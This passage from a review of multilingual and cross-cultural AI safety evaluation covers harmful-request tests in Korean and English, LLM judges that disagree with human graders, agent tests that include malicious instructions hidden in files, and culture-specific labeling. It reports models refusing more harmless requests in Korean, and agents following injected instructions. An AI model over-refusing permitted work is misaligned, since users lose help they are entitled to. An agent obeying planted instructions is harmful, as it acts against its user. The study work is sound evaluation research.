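Only the interactions for K-EXAONE and Kanana 2 remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 14 models at once. These interactions may arise because Korean wording and a Korean setting both signal "Korea" to the model, so the second adds little to the first. The other two Korean models had slightly negative interactions, so a positive interaction is not a general feature of models built for Korean. Ten of the 14 interactions were positive, which is not enough to establish a pattern across models (p = 0.18).

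Some of the lower risk comes from general caution. The five closed models, which only their developers can run, refused 7.0% of harmless requests in English and 11.3% of the same requests in Korean. For the open models, refusals rose from 4.6% to 5.9%. In the Korean setting, switching from English to Korean raised the closed models' refusals from 10.9% to 14.7%. A developer who looked only at harmful requests would count this added caution as better safety.

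When the researchers left refusals out, 12 of the 14 models still had a significant linguistic drop, so refusals don't explain all of it. This comparison is imperfect because a model may refuse different tasks in each language, so the remaining answers may not cover the same tasks. Weak Korean could also make harmful answers less useful, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because two models built for Korean, HyperCLOVA X and K-EXAONE, had larger drops than average. Grading errors are another possible cause. Human graders checked 97 tasks and found a drop in all five models they looked at, though it was significant for only two.

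The researchers examined 1,048 cases in which a model behaved differently in the two languages. In about a third, the model refused the English version and answered the Korean one, the reverse of the average pattern. The setting could also change whether a model answered. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a request about acquiring an illegal weapon when it was set in Dallas, but refused when it was set in Incheon, citing local law.

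### Studies that found the opposite

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, found that harmful requests adapted to Korea succeeded more often than direct translations. They developed the method that Choi and colleagues later used, and the two teams share members, so their results are not fully independent. Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that culturally adapted requests succeeded more often in *KSAFE-MM*, a Korean test that combines text with images.

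These findings conflict on the same comparison. Kim's and Choi's teams compared translated requests with adapted ones, both in Korean, as in the bottom row of the two-by-two table. In that row of ROK-FORTRESS, the Korean setting lowered the risk score for 11 of 14 models.

Lee and colleagues see the results as complementary. *CAGE* covers a broad range of harms, uses requests written by a language model and counts each answer as a success or a failure. *KSAFE-MM* adds images and new questions about sensitive Korean topics, whereas Lee and colleagues' adaptation mostly swaps one institution or place for another.

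The different subjects explain only part of the gap. Choi and colleagues found that, in Korean, adaptation changed the attack success rate by only 0.6 points for violence and extremism, and lowered it by 3.0 points for sensitive information about organizations. Both results are close to those in ROK-FORTRESS. But the rate rose by 21.3 points for illegal activities and 19.5 points for security threats, which ROK-FORTRESS also covers.

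Differences between the models tested may matter more. The main comparisons by Kim and Choi's teams used small open models that don't appear in ROK-FORTRESS. Lee and colleagues suggest that local settings expose weaknesses in models with less safety training but make leading models more cautious. The simplest way to check would be to run the same models on both sets of requests, which nobody has done yet.

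### What happened with plain requests

How the researchers developed their harmful requests could also have produced the drop in Korean. Experts refined them by trying them repeatedly on mostly American models. A request that relies on careful English phrasing may stop working in translation, and the model would then look safer in Korean without being any more cautious.

To test this, Lee and colleagues reduced every request to one or two plain sentences, without any attempt to get past safeguards. They measured how often each model answered instead of refusing. The average rate was 9.6%, and it was only 0.9 percentage points lower in Korean than in English.

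That average combines opposite results. The five closed models answered 4.5 points less often in Korean, while the five open models from outside Korea answered 6.0 points more often. Two of the four Korean models answered less often in Korean, HyperCLOVA X by 15.0 points and Kanana 2 by 7.1 points, and the other two barely changed.

Models refused most of the plain requests in both languages, which left little room for a large drop. That can explain why the average drop shrank but not why the open models reversed direction. Those models probably appeared safer in Korean because of how the researchers had developed the English requests. The closed models seem somewhat more cautious in Korean whatever the style of the request.

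The reversal helps reconcile ROK-FORTRESS with older studies, which found that translating a harmful request could weaken a model's safeguards. It doesn't settle the disagreement with *CAGE*, because that disagreement is about Korean settings rather than the Korean language.

### Withholding countries from training

Another way to isolate culture is to keep the language fixed and leave some countries out of a model's training. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,661 English dialogues between two characters from different countries. The characters disagree over a value, such as how much it matters to make one's parents proud. A model has to decide when a mediator should step in, then write what the mediator says.

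The researchers first trained three small open models on most of the dialogues. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in choosing the right moment rose from 32.7% to 98.1%. To test whether the models had learned something general, they retrained them with certain scenarios left out. One version left out every scenario involving China, Canada or Japan, another left out one survey question about which kinds of neighbors people accept, and a third left out the five most common scenario texts. An LLM judge rated the mediator's words from 1 to 5.

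| Left out of training | Scenarios left out | Timing accuracy, Llama / Gemma 2 9B | Judge's rating, Llama / Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the usual test set | 158 | 98.1% / 96.9% | 4.2 / 4.3 |
| Five most common texts | 222 | 96.8% / 97.3% | 3.8 / 4.1 |
| One survey question | 330 | 97.9% / 95.2% | 3.6 / 4.1 |
| Three countries | 905 | 84.2% / 79.4% | 2.0 / 2.1 |

For these two models, only leaving out countries caused a large drop. The language was English throughout, so it can't have caused the drop. The researchers conclude that the models depend on what they have learned about particular countries. The third and smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, got worse in all three tests. Its timing accuracy fell from 91.8% to 39.0% without the three countries and to about 75% in the other two tests.

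The country test also removed more than half of all the dialogues, far more than the other tests. Some or all of the drop could come from having fewer examples. Removing 905 scenarios at random would show how much, but the paper does not report doing this.

The tests differ less clearly on a third measure, how far the mediator moved a speaker towards accepting the other speaker's culture. Llama scored 0.70 without the three countries and 0.74 without the common texts. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the dialogues, so "Japan" here means that model's picture of Japanese people. The experiment is useful mainly for its design, which can test whether a skill learned from some countries carries over to others.

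### Cultural assumptions that come with a language

A crossed design lets the researcher choose the language and the setting separately, but a model can still infer a setting from the language when the question names none. Jain and Chopra (2026) tested this in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* with 20 requests for advice on topics such as health, business and education, none of which mentioned a culture. They translated the questions from English into Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew, and collected ten answers to each question in each language from five small and mid-sized open models.

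They then translated every answer into English and had an LLM judge decide which culture it reflected. The judge matched most answers to the culture associated with the original language. A person who asks for business advice in Hindi may get advice that assumes an Indian setting, even if they never mention India. That suits a user in Delhi but may not suit a Hindi speaker who runs a shop in London.

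The size of this effect is uncertain. The judge had to assign one of six labels, such as Indian, Chinese or English/Western, even to generic advice, because no label meant "no particular culture". Translated answers can also keep traces of their original language in their phrasing, which could help the judge tell them apart even if the advice itself is the same.

Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew also received lower quality ratings than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against Hindi text, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. After translation, the answers first written in English still scored higher than those first written in Hindi. The lower ratings therefore seem to reflect the answers themselves and not the language the judge read them in.

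In a separate test, the researchers asked one model, Qwen3-14B, more than 750 questions from CulturalBench, a benchmark of factual knowledge about different cultures. The questions covered 29 regions, and they asked each one in all six languages, so the language changed while the subject stayed fixed. The model's accuracy differed significantly between languages. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered accuracy, but accuracy did not vary between strings the way it did between languages, so the language differences are probably not just the effect of small changes to the input.

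This shows that language affects answers to cultural questions, but not that each language helps particularly with questions about its own culture. That would require an interaction between language and culture, with Chinese, for example, helping more on questions about China than on questions about Brazil. The reported significance test compares the languages overall and does not test for this interaction. The MultiLoKo results offer some indirect support for it, since models mostly did better on local questions in the local language, whereas they usually do worse outside English on general questions.

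If models infer a setting from the language, tasks that mention no place don't fully isolate the effect of language. A Korean request that names no country may still lead the model to assume Korea. The linguistic drop in ROK-FORTRESS could then be partly due to the assumed setting. Naming the country in every version would reduce this problem.

### What one language pair cannot establish

Lee and colleagues limit their findings to English and Korean, and to American and South Korean settings. Their design can show that Korean wording changed a model's behavior, but not whether the change is specific to Korean or would occur in any language other than English. The Korean setting also combines different laws, less familiar institutions and the conflict with North Korea, and the contextual drop does not separate their effects.

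Results in one language can give a misleading picture of another. Choi and colleagues found that EXAONE 3.5, a small model from the Korean company LG, gave harmful answers to 25.4% of requests translated into Korean and 68.2% of those translated into Khmer. Gemma 3 12B gave harmful answers more often in Korean (19.6%) than in Khmer (15.6%). Lee and colleagues also repeated MultiJail, an older safety test, in ten languages, but that test changes only the language of the requests, not their setting.

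Every task in ROK-FORTRESS was also written in English first and then translated into Korean. Researchers could check how much this matters by writing requests in Korean, refining them on Korean models and then translating them into English. If the English versions then had lower risk scores, the drop would come from translating a carefully developed request, whichever language it was written in.

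More language pairs would help, but adding them takes a lot of work. Lee and colleagues' contributors spent 30 to 60 minutes adapting each culture-specific task. At that rate, adapting all 670 of these tasks for one more country would take 335 to 670 hours.

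## Who grades the answers, and how reliable the grades are in each language

A lower score in one language can come from the grader as well as from the system. On a multiple-choice test the risk is small, because a program only has to compare the chosen letter with the key. Free-text answers have to be read, and ROK-FORTRESS and many similar tests use an LLM judge for this. A judge that reads English better than Korean will make different mistakes in the two languages, and those mistakes become part of the measured gap.

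### How grading errors create or hide a gap

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of requests in both languages A and B. The judge misses 2% of the unsafe answers in A and 15% in B, and never flags a safe answer by mistake. The last row of the table shows what happens if the model is actually less safe in B.

| Invented example | True failure rate | Failures the judge misses | Reported failure rate |
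|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 20% | 2% | 19.6% |
| Language B, equally safe | 20% | 15% | 17.0% |
| Language B, less safe | 23% | 15% | 19.6% |

In the second row, the model is equally safe in both languages, but the judge's grades make it look 2.6 points safer in B. In the third row, a real gap of 3 points does not show up in the judge's grades.

Judges can also flag acceptable answers. If p is the true failure rate, m the share of failures the judge misses and f the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags, then:

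reported failure rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

When most answers are acceptable, wrongly flagging acceptable answers distorts the reported failure rate more than missing the same share of failures. If 20% of answers are true failures, a grader that misses 5% of them lowers the reported rate by 1 percentage point, while a grader that flags 5% of the acceptable answers raises it by 4.

### The multilingual joint test

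An LLM judge usually grades free-text answers first, using a rubric that defines an acceptable answer. People then regrade some or all of the answers, and a rule determines which grade counts if they disagree with the judge.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from early 2025 that used all of these steps. Government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union ran it together, led by Singapore. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They reported the results under the labels A and B, without identifying which model was which.

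The English test had 699 prompts: 251 about jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions), 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of the prompts were harmless. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts, using people and translation software, and native speakers checked them. Some languages had only part of the test.

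Under the rubric, an acceptable answer had to be safe and relevant. It could state facts but could not enable, endorse or encourage harm. For jailbreaking, the rubric had a specific question about each answer, such as whether it revealed a password. Graders separately recorded whether the model had refused. A third model graded the answers, and then people who knew the language graded them. If the grades differed, the human grade counted.

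Human graders judged 85.1% of model A's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of model B's. Both models stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of their English results in every language. They did worst on jailbreaking, where at least one model's acceptability rate fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

On privacy, by contrast, model A scored about 8% lower in English than in its best other language, and model B about 14% lower. Comparing English with the best of several languages makes the difference look large, and some of the samples were small. For example, both models scored 6 to 8 points higher in French than in English on one set of 36 privacy questions, a difference of only two or three answers.

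An acceptable grade did not always mean that a model had recognized a risk. The Telugu grader marked many answers as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. The French team also found answers that were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood its instructions.

### Where the judge and the human graders disagreed

The judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of grades in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The mix of prompts may explain part of this order. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested it, and they did not test it in Cantonese. The amount of digital text in a language does not explain the order, since Japanese had the most disagreement and Kiswahili was among the four languages at 5% or below.

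The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. In one French case, it also passed an answer that quoted a password while declining to reveal it.

The Japanese team published the full counts for 400 answers from each model, which show the direction of the errors:

| Japanese answers | Unacceptable to human graders | Of these, passed by the judge | Acceptability, human grades | Acceptability, judge's grades |
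|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 40 | 79.8% | 89.8% |
| Model 2 | 30 | 19 | 92.5% | 97.3% |

The judge never flagged an answer that the human graders accepted, but it missed 49% of one model's failures and 63% of the other's. This is a serious weakness in a safety screen, though the Japanese team considers the judge promising for that use. Overall agreement on acceptability was still high, at 90% and 95%, because most answers were acceptable. The judge also found a smaller difference between the two models than the human graders did, 7.5 points instead of 12.8.

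The judge also misgraded some refusals in Farsi. It recognized a refusal only at the start of an answer, but the models often explained first and declined later, or offered a legal alternative without ever saying no. The Farsi grader suggests that the models had picked up a norm of politeness, since a flat refusal can seem rude. If so, a cultural difference in phrasing caused these grading errors.

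Some of the headline disagreement between the judge and the human graders seems to be about refusals rather than safety. The French team reports that the two agreed on acceptability in 97% of tasks. On two of the three datasets, they disagreed about refusals in 8% of tasks, close to the headline 8.3%.

### Limits of the human grades

The human grades were not fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Farsi and Telugu had one grader each. In Japan, the graders could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have brought their grades closer to the judge's. With blind grading, they could have disagreed with the judge even more.

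Different people graded each language, so differences in how strict they were could look like differences between languages. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English grades and those in other languages to real differences in the answers, but the rest may come from the graders. In one case, the French and English answers had similar content, but only the French grader considered it detailed enough to be harmful. Grades can also depend on which country's law the grader applies. The Cantonese grader applied Canadian law and considered one copyright request harmless because the copyright had expired.

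Models also did not always answer in the language of the prompt. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62% of the answers to one set of Japanese prompts were in English. A "Telugu" score based mostly on English answers reflects what a Telugu speaker would receive, but it is little evidence of how well the judge reads Telugu.

The results come from one run per language, although the institutes repeated the test in a few languages and found the results consistent enough. Both models are now old, so their acceptability rates are a poor guide to current systems. The types of grading error are more likely to remain relevant, but newer judges may make them less often.

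### The follow-up test on agents

The same network of institutes then tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report results for 156 tasks in each of nine languages, adding Hindi to the earlier set and dropping Cantonese and Malay. The tasks were about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the tools were simulated. To grade a task, a judge had to read the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer.

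There were two agents and two judges. Each pair consisted of a large closed model and a smaller open one. The smaller judge officially supports only English.

To pass, the agent had to refuse harmful requests from the user. If the user's request was harmless but a file or website contained a malicious instruction, the agent could neither follow that instruction nor refuse the user's task. If a harmless request was unclear or carried a hidden risk, the agent had to complete it safely or ask for clarification.

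Graders marked a task "NA" when a technical failure made it impossible to assess. The report defines its two main measures as follows:

pass rate = tasks that human graders passed / all tasks

discrepancy rate = tasks where judge and human disagree / tasks not marked NA

Unassessable tasks lower the pass rate but do not affect the discrepancy rate. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 156 tasks, fails 80 and crashes on 16. Its pass rate is 38.5%, but it would be 42.9% if the crashed tasks were excluded. An agent whose tools break more often in Telugu will look less safe in Telugu even if it does no more harm.

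The larger agent's pass rate averaged 46% across languages and ranged from about 33% to 57%. The smaller agent's averaged 23% and ranged from 14% to 35%. The larger agent did best in English, but the smaller one passed 24% of tasks in English, compared with 35% in French.

Technical ability explains some of these differences. In Telugu, pass rates were about 25 points lower than in English for the larger agent and 10 points lower for the smaller one. Both agents also left harmful fraud tasks half finished more often than in English. In Farsi, the smaller agent did 8 points better than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The Farsi team thinks this happened because the agents were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

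### How the judges did on agents

Across languages, the larger judge disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute. It concludes that judges cannot yet reliably replace people for this work. The language teams' own reports give more detail:

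| Language | Fraud, larger / smaller judge | Leaks, larger / smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| French | 10% / 14% | 20% / 34% |
| Korean | 9% / 16% | 25% / 28% |
| English | 12% / 16% | 20% / 34% |
| Hindi | 27% / 44% | 25% / 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% / 38% | 45% / 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% / 45% | 52% / 65% |

In Farsi, the judges disagreed with human graders on 22% and 27% of all tasks, and in Telugu on 35 to 40%. Several figures in the table exceed the overall maximums of 36% and 41%, so the teams probably did not all count disagreements the same way. The Mandarin team attributes part of its disagreement rate to NA cases, which the official formula leaves out.

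Most of the judges' errors were lenient. A typical error was passing an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the human graders. In Farsi, the smaller judge's errors varied by topic, and it was mostly too lenient on fraud but more often too strict than too lenient on leaks.

Such errors can reverse a comparison between languages. The Japanese team looked at 25 tasks with no harmful user intent and no malicious instructions. Human graders passed one agent on 28% of these tasks in English and 35% in Japanese, while an LLM judge passed it on 72% in English and 48% in Japanese. The agent therefore scored 24 points lower in Japanese than in English under the LLM judge, although it scored 7 points higher under human grading. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few tasks.

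### Giving a judge the same answer in several languages

In the joint tests, both the answers and the human graders changed with the language, so the disagreement rates do not isolate the judge's effect. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) kept the content fixed by using Google Translate to put 356 English questions and their answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges graded every version on six yes-or-no criteria, including safety, refusal and cultural sensitivity. Apart from translation errors, any change in a judge's grade between versions was due to the language.

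Raw agreement is misleading here. Suppose that a judge calls 98 of 100 answers safe in English and 98 safe in Hindi, but flags two different answers in each language. Its grades match on 96 answers, yet two sets of random grades with the same totals would match about as often. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. When the judges graded the safety of answers about automated decisions and regulated fields such as finance, Command A's grades matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5's grades matched only 80.0% of the time, but it had the highest alpha of the judges, 0.58. Haiku graded most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, so its grades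 varied more from answer to answer.

The judges were usually more consistent about violence and other obvious harms. They were least reliable on cultural sensitivity, meaning whether an answer took account of cultural cues in the question. On the advice and decision questions, alpha for this criterion was between 0.09 and 0.36 for four judges and 0.75 for Haiku. A cultural sensitivity score from one of these judges could therefore change with the language even if the answer's content did not. GPT-4o mini gave every answer the same grade, so its agreement was perfect but alpha could not be calculated.

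The problem also affects judges that choose the better of two answers. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) tested four judges on the same material in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. All four were most accurate in English, and changing the language reversed 10.7 to 14.4% of their choices. A language model wrote the Chinese and mixed versions, and no bilingual person checked all of them, so some reversals may come from changes in meaning.

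### Reward models

Some graders affect the system they grade. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with a superficial feature, the language model can learn to produce that feature.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested reward models on questions from ten cultures. Each model had to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, so guessing would give 25%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%. The models scored lowest on questions about values and highest on questions about safety.

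A high score does not show what a reward model is responding to. The researchers therefore took 100 questions each from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture and altered the answers in four ways:

- They changed the central cultural content but kept any label naming the culture.
- They removed the label.
- They changed the language of the answer.
- They rephrased the sentences.

A good grader should react strongly to changes in cultural content and weakly to changes in labels, language or phrasing. Only three of the ten reward models did so, and they had the best scores on the main test. The other seven reacted more to labels, language or phrasing than to cultural content.

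However, a grader has some reason to mark down an English answer to a question asked in Arabic, because the person asking usually wants the answer in Arabic. Graders' reactions to labels and rephrasing are clearer evidence of a problem.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to write cultural criteria before choosing an answer. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 62.6% to 78.8%. Much of that gain may come from the training data, since an existing reward model rose from 54.6% to 75.5% when the researchers retrained it in a comparable way on their data.

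### Validating a judge for each language

Researchers rarely check judges this closely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that most relied on a single judge. Many had tested whether the judge agreed with people in at least one language, but good agreement in English or French is little evidence that it will do so in Telugu. Only one of the 33 combined several judges' verdicts into a final grade. Voting can cancel out random errors, but it doesn't help when the same opening warning misleads all the judges.

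Validation starts with the rubric, because graders in every language need the same ruling on borderline cases, such as whether a warning followed by partial instructions counts as a failure. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for evaluators, which covers scoring criteria as part of making results comparable.

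At least two native speakers should then grade a random sample of answers in each language without seeing the judge's verdicts. How often they agree with each other shows how clear the task is and limits how often the judge can be expected to agree with them. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed, or the graders won't find the failures it missed.

From this sample, researchers can estimate the judge's miss rate m and false-alarm rate f in each language. These are more useful than a single agreement rate, which was 90% for the Japanese judge that missed half of one model's failures. They also make it possible to correct the reported failure rate:

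corrected failure rate = (reported failure rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

In the invented example, language B had a reported rate of 17%, a miss rate of 15% and no false alarms. Dividing 17% by 0.85 gives the true rate of 20%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. Suppose people grade 200 answers in language B and find 40 failures, of which the judge missed 6. The miss rate is 15%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. Even if the reported failure rate of 17% were exact, the corrected rate could be from about 18% to 24%. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a very poor judge but too small to confirm a gap of 2 or 3 points between languages.

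A judge's error rate also depends on the system it grades. On the Kiswahili fraud tasks, the larger judge disagreed with human graders on 19.5% of the larger agent's results and 40.3% of the smaller agent's, whose behavior was more often ambiguous. Researchers therefore need to validate a judge again when they use it on a different model, and also when they change the judge or its instructions.

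## When local norms change the right answer

In the multilingual joint test, one supposedly harmful request was not harmful under the law the graders applied. The Canadian team translated 100 prompts about intellectual property into Hong Kong Cantonese, then graded the answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". Eliot died in 1965, and Vij and colleagues note that Canadian copyright in his work expired on January 1, 2016, so a model that helped with the request did nothing wrong under Canadian law. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, the same help could be unlawful until the end of 2035.

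This is an answer shift, which better translation can't remove. The LLM judge didn't remove it either, because it didn't account for the regional context.

Customs can have the same effect as laws. Suppose people at sites A and B label the same 100 English comments as offensive or acceptable. Each group labels 30 as offensive, but only 20 comments are on both lists. A moderation system that matches A's labels exactly scores 100% at A and 80% at B, with the same comments and the same behavior. By B's standard, it misses 10 offensive comments and removes 10 acceptable ones.

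More generally, let d be the share of comments on which the sites disagree, a the system's accuracy on the other comments, and s the share of disputed comments on which it sides with A. If the system gives the same answers at both sites:

score at A = (1 − d)a + ds

score at B = (1 − d)a + d(1 − s)

score at A − score at B = d(2s − 1)

The gap between the two scores depends only on the disputed comments. Their average can't exceed 1 − d/2, which is 90% in this example, unless the system gives different answers at the two sites.

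### Common and local standards

Common-standard scoring grades every site's answers with the same answer key, while local-standard scoring uses each site's own key. The table applies both to the 100 comments, with A's labels as the common standard.

| System | Common standard, at A / at B | Local standard, at A / at B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows A's labels everywhere | 100% / 100% | 100% / 80% |
| Follows B's labels everywhere | 80% / 80% | 80% / 100% |
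| Follows each site's own labels | 100% / 80% | 100% / 100% |

A common standard shows whether a system meets one fixed requirement everywhere. It makes scores comparable between sites, because a change in score on the same comments means the system's behavior changed. But it penalizes the system in the last row for adapting to B.

Scoring against a local standard measures how often the system does what people at a site consider right. It allows a fair comparison of two systems at the same site. Comparing one system's local scores between sites shows where it serves people better, but not where it is more capable. The system in the first row scores lower at B only because people there want something else.

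Somebody has to choose the common standard, and A's labels are not neutral. A company could instead remove every comment that either site finds offensive. Under local standards, that policy would score 90% at both sites, and its only errors would be removing acceptable comments. Removing only the comments that both sites find offensive would also score 90% at both, but the errors would all be offensive comments left up. A later section discusses whether a system should follow a local norm that is itself harmful.

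### Hate speech labels from five countries

Real disagreement can be as large as in the invented example. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, a set of 1,580 English social media posts. An older, mostly North American collection supplied 980 of them. The other 600 came from Reddit and YouTube, with 150 each from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people from each of those countries and five from the United States labeled every post as hate speech or not, and the majority view in each country became that country's label.

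The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Between pairs of countries, labels matched on an average of 78.8% of the posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

Some of this disagreement arises because five people are a small sample. To check this, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 people who had labeled each post, ignoring nationality. These groups agreed on about 81% of posts, only 2 points more than the average pair of countries. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was 7 points lower than between the random groups, a gap far larger than chance would explain. Nationality therefore matters, but most of the disagreement between a typical pair of countries would also appear between two mixed groups.

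The check probably understates the effect of nationality, because each random group contains people from several countries. Comparing two groups from the same country would be a better baseline, but it would need at least ten people per country for each post. The researchers also recruited people through three different platforms, one for Singapore, one for the United States and one for the other three countries, so Singapore's labels could differ partly because of who uses its platform.

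People can disagree about a label for reasons other than different norms. When the researchers looked for the likely reasons for disagreement in 400 of the disputed posts, they attributed 44.3% of it to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjective judgments, such as opinions on divisive topics. Readers in Singapore who miss a South African joke have misunderstood the post, so their label is little evidence of what they would find hateful.

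GPT-4's labels matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. Noise in the labels can't fully explain the gap. On posts where all five people from a country agreed, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones.

Singapore and South Africa disagreed on 26% of posts, and GPT-4 scored 74.7% against Singapore's labels and 78.0% against South Africa's. By the formulas above, it was right on about 86% of the posts where the two countries agreed, and it matched South Africa's labels on about 57% of the posts where they disagreed. Those disputed posts account for about 14.7 of its 25.3 points of error in Singapore. Better reading of English could not remove such errors in both countries at once, because any answer to a disputed post is wrong by one country's labels.

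When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", its score against Singapore's labels fell slightly, to 73.3%, even though naming the country should allow a model to adapt. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one may do better. The experiment is easy to repeat, and it shows whether a model only needs to be told the country or can't apply the country's norms even when told.

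### Cultural background after age, gender and ethnicity

Two countries' labels can also differ because one group of raters is younger or has more women. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, separated these effects. They searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets, CREHate among them, that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. The researchers assigned each rater to a cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey. Then they fitted a statistical model to each dataset:

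rating = baseline + cultural zone + age + gender + ethnicity + rater + item + error

The rater term captures how strict a rater is in general, and the item term captures how unsafe an item looks to raters overall. Two of the datasets had no data on ethnicity.

Adding raters' cultural zone to a model that already included demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. It reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 4.64% on average, but the average falls to 2.7% without CulturalFrames, where the reduction was 18.5%. CulturalFrames raters judged only items made for their own culture, so an effect of culture is hard to tell apart from an effect of the items. Culture has a detectable effect on how strict raters are, but cultural zone explains little of how individual raters differ.

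An average can also hide disagreement about particular items. Two zones may be equally strict overall while objecting to different things. Saakyan and colleagues therefore divided countries into four groups, according to whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they give priority to survival or to self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would consider it unsafe. For each item and group q:

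S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_t) × …

Here H_q is the probability that most people in group q would call the item unsafe, given the ratings collected so far. The other groups with enough ratings are r, t and so on. The researchers flagged an item if S_q was above 0.5.

One comment attacked the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional countries that favor self-expression found it offensive, and none of the eight from secular countries that favor self-expression did. Using only those two groups, H is 98.4% for the first and 0.2% for the second, so S is about 0.98. Much weaker evidence can also pass the threshold. S is 0.64 if two of three raters in one group object and none of three in another do.

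In the four largest datasets that allowed this analysis, 10.9% to 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the overall rate fell to about 3%, which means many of the flagged items depend on a few votes. The 10% figure also adds together the items that would be missed by leaving out each group in turn. In D3, a dataset of offensive comments, leaving out countries with traditional and survival values would have missed 289 items, or 6.5%, while leaving out secular countries with survival values would have missed only 12.

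The researchers also tested whether a language model could stand in for missing raters, using four fairly small models and three datasets. On D3, the only dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models did not consistently beat labeling every item unsafe. Two of the models did better at spotting items the groups would disagree on. A developer with a small budget could therefore use a model to choose which items need ratings from more places, but not to supply those ratings.

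### Tests built on local norms

In CREHate and the other rating datasets, people judge existing items, but a test of local norms can also start from the norms. For *SafeWorld*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-turbo for 100 cultural or legal guidelines for each of the 50 most populous countries, and then for guidelines for regions and ethnic groups within those countries. For example, according to the paper, national law in India restricts the slaughter of cows, but West Bengal allows it. Two language models checked the guidelines, one of them against web sources, and then human reviewers from different countries did. The final collection has 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 laws and policies.

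From these the researchers made 2,342 questions of four kinds:

- In some, the user describes breaking a local norm without realizing it, and the model should point this out. An example of such a norm is that a green hat is an offensive gift in China.
- Others describe the same kind of situation but name no place, and the model should mention the main places where it would be a problem.
- Some ask the model to rank two cultures or impose one's rules on the other, which it should decline to do.
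- The rest describe behavior that follows local norms, and the model should answer without raising an alarm.

The last kind matters because a model that warned about everything would otherwise look culturally aware.

For the first two kinds, an LLM judge extracts the norms that an answer mentions and compares them with the reference list:

faithfulness = norms in both the answer and the list / norms in the answer

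coverage = norms in both the answer and the list / norms in the list

If a list has four relevant norms and an answer mentions three norms, two of them on the list, the answer's faithfulness is 2/3 and its coverage is 1/2. A separate check looks for web sources that support norms missing from the list, because those norms may also be real.

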